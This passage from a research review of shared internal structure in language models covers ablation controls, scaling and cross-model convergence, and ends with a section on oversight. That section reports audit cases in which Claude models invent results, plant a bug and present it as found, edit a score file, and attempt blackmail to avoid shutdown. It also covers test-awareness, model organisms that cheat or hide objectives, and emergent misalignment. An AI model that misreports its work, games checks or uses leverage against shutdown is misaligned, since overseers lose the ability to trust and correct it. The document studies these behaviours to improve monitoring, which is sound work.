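The control is to train a new classifier after the removal. Jiang did this for models trained on brackets, on odd and even counts and on combining permutations, and the new classifiers almost always worked as well as the old ones. The next step is to remove the new classifier's direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. On the counting and permutation tasks, removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing one direction had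 eliminated at most 4.9%, and removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

This procedure also has limits. It often removed 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, which is too many to call a small bottleneck. The random sets matched the removed set in number of dimensions but not in variance. In one Mamba run, the model still solved the task after the removal even though no linear classifier could recover the answer, perhaps because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

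The same distinction applies to the tasks the model could still do after Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens vectors. Those tasks don't require the information in that form, but they may still require the information itself.

### Backups and counterweights

The standard example of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, which has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them changes the model's original preference of 2.57 for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. An experimenter who saw only this small change would conclude that the task barely depends on the three heads, so backup heads make a bottleneck look weaker than it is.

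Gong and colleagues find the backups by removing each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after the main heads are gone:

growth = effect with the main heads gone − effect in the intact model

A backup head does little in the intact model and much more after three particular heads are removed. Ranking heads by this increase placed a backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general.

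Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They argue that some components always push against the main one, and that removing the main one merely releases them. They describe such a counterweight with a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

The dose is 1 when the main component works normally, 0 when its signal is gone and −1 when it signals the opposite answer. For a counterweight, γ is negative. Suppose a counterweight's own part is 3 and its γ is −3. It contributes 0 in the normal run and 3 when the signal is gone, so an ordinary ablation can't distinguish it from a dormant backup. A dose of ½ can, because the counterweight would contribute 1.5, whereas a backup that switches on only after a serious failure might still contribute nothing.

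Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with seven to nine billion weights, using a task of judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 directions that the main component could affect, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task also behaved as counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be rarer elsewhere.

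Ablation can also understate a component's role even when nothing compensates for its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives an example of a model that answers "no" if its score is negative and "yes" if it is positive. On one prompt, two components each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. On another, each contributes +1.

copy one component from the other prompt: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer changes

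remove one component: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the answer stays the same

We therefore can't conclude from a successful patch that all the content goes through one component, or from a failed ablation that the component is irrelevant. The control is to remove both components together, which in this example leaves a score of 0 and no preference.

### Copying into an unused route

Patching a subspace can also change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) describes this. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but later layers ignore it and get the city from elsewhere. The second entry is always 0, but later layers would respond if a patch changed it.

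An experimenter now tests the diagonal direction, which mixes the two entries equally. The Paris activation, (1, 0), has a component of (0.5, 0.5) along it, and the Rome activation, (−1, 0), has a component of (−0.5, −0.5). Swapping the Paris component into the Rome run gives:

(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the answer may change to Paris. The direction appears to encode the city, but only because the patch turned a difference in an ignored entry into a signal in an unused entry. This makes a bottleneck look stronger than it is.

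Ablation doesn't expose the mistake. Removing the diagonal direction from the Rome activation gives (−0.5, 0.5), which also disturbs the second entry and may change the answer. Khemais notes that the illusion can pass the usual tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

A better control splits the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then patches each separately. Here, patching the second entry alone replaces 0 with 0, and patching the first alone has no effect. The risk is greatest when researchers choose directions for their effect on the output, as with the J-lens. One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues partly addresses this risk. They built concept representations from ordinary prompts, and swapping only the J-space part of those representations still changed most answers.

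### Controls for each claim

| Claim | Possible fault | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training created a low-rank structure | The output layer limits the rank | Compare with the limit and with an untrained model |
| Many tasks need a subspace | Removing it was a larger edit than the comparison | Remove equal variance along other directions |
| The model uses the information in it | The information is readable but ignored | Intervene before the layers that could use it |
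| A task does not need it | The information survives, or other components compensate | Train a new classifier after the removal; remove suspected backups as well; vary the dose |
| It carries task content | The patch opened an unused route | Patch the parts that later layers use and ignore separately |
| All the content goes through it | The patch found only one of several routes | Block the other routes, and remove components together |

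## Whether the structure persists across size, training and separately trained models

Most of the experiments so far used fully trained models with about seven billion weights. A structure found in these models might be missing from a model ten times larger or appear only late in training. If separately trained models all develop it, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

### The shared subspace in larger models

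Shao and colleagues repeated their main test on three more Llama models, using four sets of multiple-choice questions on which guessing would average about 21%.

| Model | Layer | Shared directions found | Unmodified | Shared directions removed | Prompt-estimated directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 129 | 69.2 | 46.3 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 88 | 61.7 | 29.7 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
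| Llama-2-70B | 56 | 13 | 77.0 | 42.2 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

*Average accuracy in percent.*

The 70-billion-weight result is useful because that model starts far above chance, while the 7-billion-weight models often did not. It loses 35 points and still keeps more than a third of its advantage over guessing. But the size of these effects is uncertain. In another set of runs on the same four question sets, the 13-billion-weight model lost 9.6 points at layer 10 instead of 32.0, and the 70-billion-weight model lost 20.3 at layer 56 instead of 34.8. Shao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

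The number of shared directions varies much more than the damage from removing them. Llama-3.1-8B has between 94 and 112 at the four depths tested, and Qwen2.5-7B has between 73 and 111. Llama-2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, has 21 at layer 32, two at layer 48, and 13 at layer 56. Removing the two at layer 48 still lowered scores by 20 points on average.

Part of this fall may come from the sharing threshold, which is fixed at 0.001 of each task's variance and is therefore stricter when PCA keeps more directions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, PCA kept 1,792 directions, so the threshold is 1.8 times the share each direction would have if the variance were spread evenly. In the largest model, it kept 4,096 directions at layer 56, so the threshold is 4.1 times an even share.

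If two directions are enough to cause the damage, they are unlikely to carry much task content. Xu and colleagues needed about 1,180 dimensions to carry the right word from one prompt to another in a model of the same width. Two directions that every task needs look more like a general precondition than task content. They might also hold an unusually large share of the activations' squared length, and Shao and colleagues don't say whether the random controls in these runs matched that share.

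The damage can also differ between question sets. At layer 39 of the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the output, removing the subspace lowered scores by 22 to 23 points on two of the four question sets, by 2 points on a third, and not at all on the fourth.

Shao and colleagues claim only that the effect is not confined to models with about seven billion weights, and they leave any trend with size to future work. That limited claim is fair, because they ran the patching experiments on only three models, all with 7 billion weights. Nobody has shown whether patching in a component from another question would still restore the right answer in a model with 70 billion weights.

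### The J-space in open models

The evidence for a J-space comes mainly from three Claude models, whose sizes Anthropic has not disclosed. Open models allow checks of the claims at known sizes, though most of these checks are informal.

*JLence*, a reproduction, rebuilt the J-lens for two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and two Gemma-2 models (2 and 9 billion), and reproduced the basic findings. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, with "France" close behind. The logit lens ranked "Paris" first six layers later. Swapping the directions for France and China changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

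The J-lens's advantage over the older logit lens seems to grow with model size. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the logit lens predicted the model's next token at least as well as the J-lens did. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-weight version, the J-lens's top word matched the model's choice 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

*JLence* could not reproduce the narrower claim that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space while routine processing does not. In Gemma-2-9B, removing 40 leading J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32%. Removing the random directions did more harm to routine abilities, reducing performance by 43%, compared with 17% for the J-space directions. Replacing Spanish with French made the model name the wrong language, as in Claude, but it also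 made the model continue the passage in French. When the experimenter swapped France for China, the model also answered "Beijing" to a question about Germany's capital, which had not happened in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

The author concludes that the selective effects appear only in much larger models. This may be right, but the experiments also differed from Anthropic's. Removing the same 40 directions on every prompt is a poor test of a structure whose active directions change with the topic. Removing 40 random directions out of 3,584 was also surprisingly harmful, since random removals of similar size did almost no damage in Shao and colleagues' models. The tests may therefore have been fragile. For the language swap, Gurnee and colleagues edited only the tokens of the question. A swap that also covered the passage would probably change the language of the continuation.

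Nanda's replication on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model supported the core claims but not the arithmetic and poetry results, so it also leaves the effect of size unclear. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

### How many directions the J-space uses

In *J-space, open models*, Elie Bakouch (2026) measured the geometry of the J-lens vectors in several open models. The results need more caution than usual because, by Bakouch's account, he is not an expert in the field, and an AI agent helped choose the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote most of the article.

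His measure of capacity is the participation ratio. PCA gives each direction a weight, the amount of variance along it, and the ratio counts how many directions carry a substantial weight:

effective directions = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Bakouch took the J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens and found between 200 and 600 effective directions in a typical middle layer. The effective number is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, so three directions with weights 4, 1 and 1 count as 6² ÷ (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Weak directions add little to this number, so Bakouch's result is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the vectors span most of the residual stream. It is also compatible with their figure of about 25 active directions, which counts only those in use at one moment.

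The bottleneck may not have an exact number of directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed Jacobians from the middle to the end of four open models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using prompts in several languages as well as code and maths. It then fitted power laws to the strengths of the Jacobians' strongest directions. A power law tapers off gradually, so any cutoff for counting directions is partly a choice.

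Bakouch warns that changing the text used to fit the lens also changes the measurement, so a capacity figure depends on both the model and the corpus. The amount of text seems less important. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a version of the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. Early layers already looked different from late ones with one prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000.

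Bakouch also tested how long the middle layers influence what the model writes. If these layers maintain thoughts over time, a small push to the residual stream there should affect the output for longer than a push elsewhere. Instead, pushes to the early layers lasted longest, followed by those to the middle layers and then the last layers. Initial measurements had seemed to support the idea because the effect of a push in the middle layers hardly faded between 12 and 96 tokens later, but they used passages of 128 tokens, where only the first few positions have 96 tokens after them. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the effect at 96 tokens in a Qwen model was 26% of the effect at 12, compared with 56% in the shorter passages.

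One boundary still appeared with the longer passages. In all six models, the reach of a push dropped substantially about 60–70% of the way through the network. This is some evidence that open models have clear workspace boundaries, which Hoel had doubted, though the boundary comes well before the depth of about 92% where Gurnee and colleagues placed the end of Claude's workspace.

The evidence for frontier models comes from Anthropic's work on three of its own models from 2025, in which swaps succeeded more often in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku. The studies of the shared subspace and of function-vector heads discussed so far covered models with up to about 70 billion weights, so it is unknown whether those structures exist in the largest current models.

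### Function-vector heads and size

In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, function-vector heads mattered more, relative to induction heads, as the models grew. But the individual heads' causal indirect effects, which measure their strength, showed no clear trend with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights, and low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama-2-7B.

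Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width may matter more than model size. The two Pythia models with the strongest heads have 256 and 128 dimensions per head, while most models of similar size have 64 to 80. Pythia-2.8B, with 80 dimensions per head, was the only model in which adding function vectors mostly failed to restore accuracy after the experimenters shuffled the examples. However, Llama-2-7B has 128 dimensions per head and still scored low, so this explanation is incomplete.

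### How the heads develop during training

Pythia's developers published copies of each model from different stages of training, which let Yin and Steinhardt compare eight checkpoints from each of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

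Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, along with those of other induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards.

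Two explanations have been proposed for why some function-vector heads have high induction scores that fall during training. Induction may be a stepping stone, with a head first learning to copy patterns and later replacing this with something more useful. Or the heads may do both jobs at once, and their induction scores fall only because they do less induction than before. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablation results, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. The first doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

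The group of heads that many tasks share is therefore not fixed early in training. An experimenter who looked for it after 1,000 steps would have found mostly heads that copy patterns, some of which would later carry task content.

### How the J-space develops during training

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides Jacobian measurements for 24 checkpoints of an open model. It reports that the obvious way to compare checkpoints, multiplying each one's Jacobian by the same 32 random directions and comparing the results, is misleading. On this test, an untrained model had a similarity of 0.509 to the fully trained one, which would suggest that much of the structure exists before any training.

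The similarity comes from the architecture. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the Jacobian always passes on a copy of its input. Suppose the test direction is (1, 0, 0), the untrained layers add (0, 1, 0) to it, and the trained layers add (0, 0, 1):

untrained result = (1, 1, 0)

trained result = (1, 0, 1)

The two results have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the layers did unrelated things. Subtracting the test direction first leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose similarity is 0. In Olmo 3, the same subtraction reduced the untrained model's score from 0.509 to 0.008, and the later checkpoints then steadily approached the final model.

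This shows that training creates the geometry of the lens, but it doesn't show when the model starts to use it. The Jacobian could approach its final form gradually even if the ability to reason with an unspoken concept appeared suddenly. Researchers would have to repeat the spider and ant swap at each checkpoint to find out when that ability appears.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space of a post-trained Claude model with that of its base model, the version before post-training. The comparison implies that the base model already had a J-space, but post-training changed what appeared in it. While the post-trained model was still reading a user's message, its J-space held reactions suited to the assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety. The model also seemed to monitor its own behaviour. When it played a character other than Claude, its J-lens lists contained words like "fictional",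 and when the experimenters began its answer with something it would not normally say, "BUT" appeared in the lists.

If pretraining creates the workspace and post-training mainly changes its contents, methods developed on base models should carry over to the assistants made from them. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that task vectors from a language model still worked after further training had enabled it to accept images. Intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining and tends to be lower in larger models, but it doesn't show which parts of a model the tasks share.

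### Whether separately trained models become alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues hypothesized that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

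Researchers compare two models by how each arranges the same items, because entry 7 of one model's activations has no relation to entry 7 of the other's. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the dot products between all pairs of items' activations in each model, puts them in a table, and scores how similar the two tables are. Rotating one model's whole space leaves its table, and therefore the score, unchanged.

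In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For unrelated data, chance similarity under CKA is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and increasing the depth of both models from four layers to 40 raises the number of pairs from 16 to 1,600.

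Their correction uses shuffling. They pair each image with the wrong caption, recompute the best match many times, and find the threshold that only 5% of these meaningless scores exceed. The corrected score is

corrected = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards the correlation was 0.45. A different measure, based only on whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, kept a correlation of about 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. The researchers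 call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

This is good evidence that earlier researchers overstated the convergence, but it doesn't rule convergence out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can remove a real trend. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, so their result may not hold for two language models, which have much more in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

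Part of the disagreement is about what "the same" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains that a measure allowing any reversible linear transformation can't distinguish two models if each has at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Stretching and shearing can then make either set of points match the other. Requiring all distances to be equal is too strict, because models of different widths and training would almost never meet that requirement.

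Bakouch's comparison of J-lens vectors gave CKA scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 between different trained models at the same relative depth. Width is unlikely to explain this, since the chance formula gives only about 0.05 to 0.15 for 200 to 600 effective directions and 4,096 words. The residual stream's pass-through might explain some of it, because every J-lens vector contains a copy of the word's unembedding vector. Two models with similar output vocabularies would therefore look alike even if their middle layers were different.

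Models can also share information that they barely use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that a classifier for whether an answer was correct transferred from one model to another with 66% accuracy. Yet removing the subspace that held this information changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. The paper also found that on hard problems, models spread their attention more thinly and their activations become more alike, so some of the similarity may come from shared difficulty with those problems rather than a shared representation of the world.

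### Moving a fact from one model to another

A causal test has to show that one model can use another's activations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for factual recall in *Plato's Key*. In their example, a recipient model is given the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They take a donor model's activation at the word "France", convert it, and substitute it for the recipient's activation at "Germany". If the recipient answers "Paris", it has used the donor's representation of France to look up a capital in its own weights.

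The conversion is deliberately simple. It subtracts the donor's average activation, rotates the result, changes its length by one fixed factor and adds the recipient's average:

converted = recipient average + scale × rotation × (donor activation − donor average)

Here is a two-dimensional example. After subtracting the averages, suppose the two models represent three countries as follows:

| Country | Donor | Recipient |
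|---|---|---|
| Germany | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Japan | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Brazil | (−2, −2) | (1, −1) |

A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the donor's points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2) to (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, −2). Halving them gives the recipient's points exactly. France was not used in the fit. If France is at (2, 2) in the donor, the turn takes it to (−2, 2) and halving takes it to (−1, 1). Adding the recipient's average of (5, 5) gives a converted activation of (4, 6).

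Real activations never match exactly, so the experimenters choose the rotation that brings the two sets of points closest together on average. They can compute it with a standard matrix decomposition, without training. The scale is the ratio of the two sets' overall spreads. The rotation may include a reflection, and it can connect spaces of different widths.

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models, drawn from 12 base models in eight families with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair they kept only the facts that both models recalled correctly. They fitted each conversion on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers using a second set, and measured success on subjects that appeared in neither set.

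In the median pair, the recipient gave the donor's answer in 41% of swaps, and the range across pairs was 34% to 46%. The best available comparison, using the recipient's own activation for "France", succeeded 55% of the time, so the converted activation worked about three quarters as often. Controls with random or shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%.

More flexible conversions rarely helped. A small trained neural network beat the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and did worse in 11. A rotation can't stretch or bend one model's space to fit the other's, so the arrangement of facts must already have been similar. Converting through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct conversion's accuracy, which suggests that the models share one arrangement rather than each pair being similar in its own way.

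The shared part is also fairly low-dimensional. When Cheng and colleagues reduced each model's activations to 256 principal components before fitting the rotation, the conversion kept a median of 74% of its accuracy. Converted activations from a donor model also helped the recipient recall 18% of the facts that it stores but normally fails to recall.

*Plato's Key* provides better evidence than CKA that separately trained language models share structure. This structure carries task content, since it determines which country's capital the model gives. But all the tests involved recalling facts. They show that different models do the same task in a similar way, not that different tasks use the same route within one model.

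Two models' activations can match under a rotation or a reordering of entries even if neither model has a common bottleneck. For example, two models might each have activations with two entries. The first model uses entry 1 to recall facts and entry 2 to find rhymes, and the second does the reverse. Swapping the entries converts either model's activations into the other's perfectly, but within each model the two tasks share nothing, and removing the entry for facts would not affect rhymes. Conversely, every model could have a common bottleneck in a form so particular to that model that no rotation would map one model's bottleneck onto another's.

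To test for a shared route, an experimenter would have to fit the rotation on facts alone and then use it to transfer the intermediate steps of other tasks, such as a planned rhyme or the first result in a sum. Even if this worked, they would still have to remove the shared directions within one model to see whether several tasks depend on them.

### Which claims have been tested where

The claims differ widely in how far anyone has tested them.

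| Claim | Across size | Across training | Across model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a shared subspace harms many tasks | 3 to 70 billion weights | Not tested | Llama, Qwen and Falcon at about 7 billion; Llama alone at other sizes |
| A component borrowed from another question works as well | 7 billion only | Not tested | Llama, Qwen and Falcon, depending on the layer |
| Swapping a J-space concept redirects several answers | 1.5 billion up to Claude Opus 4.5 | Not tested by checkpoint | Claude, Qwen and Gemma |
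| Flexible tasks need the J-space and routine ones do not | Three Claude models; not found in open models up to 9 billion | Not tested | Claude only |
| Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples | 70 million to 7 billion | Heads followed through training in seven Pythia models | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 |
| A rotation carries facts between models | 1.5 to 27 billion | Not tested | Eight families |

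*"Not tested" refers to the studies discussed here.*

The claim that only flexible reasoning needs the workspace most clearly separates the workspace view from the others, but it has the narrowest support. Repeating Gurnee and colleagues' removal experiment, including its changing set of active directions, on open models of several sizes from one family would show whether this selectivity appears with scale or is particular to Claude. The rotation result has the widest support but provides the least evidence about whether tasks share a bottleneck.

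## Whether shared structure helps oversight or creates a single point of failure

So far, researchers have shown only in Claude that flexible reasoning needs the workspace and routine work does not. If other models work the same way, the people who oversee them would know to look in the workspace for plans to deceive, because making such plans usually takes flexible reasoning. They might also be able to change the plans there. But a small part that many tasks need can be a single point of failure, where one fault or hostile edit affects all of those tasks.

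### Reading a model before it answers

Testers usually check whether a model will do something harmful by letting it act and having a person or a second model grade the result. A J-lens reading takes much less work, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, on activations that the model computes anyway. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how well different models recognise danger, takes its reading at the end of the prompt, so one pass over the prompt replaces several hundred steps of text generation and a call to the grading model. Making the lens also takes little data. In Nanda's experience, ten passages of 128 tokens seem to be enough.

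An easy reading of a model's internal state is useful only if it reveals something that the output does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives several examples from Anthropic's audits of its own models. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor gave it made-up results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported research progress that it had invented. At a point inside the false results, the J-lens lists contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. An auditor who saw only the answer could not have told whether the model had suspected the results were fake or had overlooked them.

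In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lists at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In a third case, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" and "realistic" appeared in the lists while it typed the false values.

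These are single transcripts in which something had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how often the same words appear during innocent work. Programmers often use "fake" data and "mock" objects, for instance, and people would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm at each one. Nanda expects many false positives as well as misses. He sees the J-lens mainly as a source of hypotheses and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He still wants to use it when auditing Google's Gemini models, because almost no existing interpretability method would meet a stricter standard.

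### Removing the suspicion of a test

In one audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. As the model reads, "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" appear in the J-lens lists, followed by "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" also appear, early in the prompt. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, so its behavior in the test is weak evidence of what it would do in real use.

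Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that express this suspicion, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and removed their directions from the workspace layers at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal. With the removal, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. Zero attempts in 180 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the ordinary audit found nothing.

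In most of the remaining runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that its suspicion was only one cause of its good behaviour.

The 7% blackmail rate comes from a model that had lost the means to represent several kinds of falsehood. It doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail people in real use, where the model would have all its directions and no test to notice. The experiment also compared the edited model only with the unedited one. Removing 28 equally active directions for unrelated words would show whether general damage can make the model less careful. The edited model almost stopped remarking on a test, which shows that the edit had its intended effect but is weaker evidence that this effect explains the blackmail. Even a doubtful lead like this is valuable to an auditor, because it reveals a behaviour to investigate by other means.

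Detecting this suspicion is harder than these results suggest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether J-lens readings taken just before the model's answer could predict a marker of test-awareness. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a prompt that leads to the marker gets a higher reading than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's version of the reading had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but results ranged from 0.821 on ordinary chat requests to 0.516, which is no better than guessing. An auditor who chooses the wrong words can therefore miss test-awareness almost completely.

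### Models with known faults

Researchers can test an auditing method on a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two such models.

The first model cheats on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers compared four stages of its training: the normal model, then the model after training on invented documents about such cheating, after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, and after safety training had partly corrected it. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, made it begin its answer with "I", and read the J-lens lists at that word. When the request was for a function to check credit-card numbers, the lists for the last three versions contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 requests, such words hardly ever appeared for the normal model.

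However, the words already appeared after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect a topic the model had read about rather than an intention. But they became more frequent after it learned to cheat and less frequent after safety training, so they seem to track the behaviour to some extent. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of a problem in any version of the model.

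The second model organism is trying to satisfy supposed biases in the programs that score its answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and it conceals this objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a model without the hidden objective. The older logit lens did not show them at the same positions in the misaligned model.

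This is a good result, but the researchers knew the secret, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them among more frequent words such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant". Two model organisms are also a small sample. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies the J-lens and several other tools to models of this kind, and finds that their interpretability depends strongly on the training method. A lens that works on faults researchers introduce deliberately may do worse on faults that arise by accident.

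### Changing the workspace by training

If a model reasons silently using representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation should also change how it reasons in that situation, even when nobody asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, cut each attempt off partway through, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model then wrote an answer, called a reflection, using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by making a save function do nothing, and it called this deceptive in its reflection. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model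 to write the reflection when given only the unfinished task and the question. The training never rewarded or corrected the model's actions in the task.

They tested the result on two sets of situations, without asking the model to reflect. In the first, the model reads a transcript of an agent that failed to find a software bug and planted one, then has to summarise its progress. In the second, the model plays a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant who should exaggerate risks to increase fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive).

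After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens lists before the model began its answer, so the researchers repeated both tests with the directions for these words removed, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
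| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

*Average deception score; lower is better.*

On the first test, removing the directions shrinks the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement seems to depend on them. The second test is less clear. Removing the directions makes the trained model worse by 0.18 and the original worse by 0.10, so the advantage falls only from 0.33 to 0.25, and about three quarters of it remains. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest depends on words outside their list, or on changes that the lens can't detect.

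The first test would be easier to interpret if it were also run on a model that learned honesty in the ordinary way, from examples of honest behaviour. That model might also lose its honesty when "honest" and "truth" are removed. If so, honesty would depend on the workspace whatever the training method, and reflection training would have no special connection to the workspace. Developers could still benefit, because they could look in one place to see whether any kind of honesty training had worked.

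### Whether harmful fine-tunes converge

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may start to misbehave more generally, such as by praising dictators. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If different harmful datasets all push a model in the same direction, developers could monitor or block that direction without anticipating every dataset.

Two papers from 2025 argued for convergence. Soligo and colleagues compared the activation directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different fine-tunes, and mostly found cosine similarities above 0.8. Arturi and colleagues compared the weights and reported that the fine-tunes share parameter subspaces.

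The convergence seems to extend to attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model with three billion weights on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas three random top-five lists would share about 0.001 heads on average. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for the financial version, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 55%, 43% and 34%. However, the test used only nine prompts, and all three versions came from the same original model.

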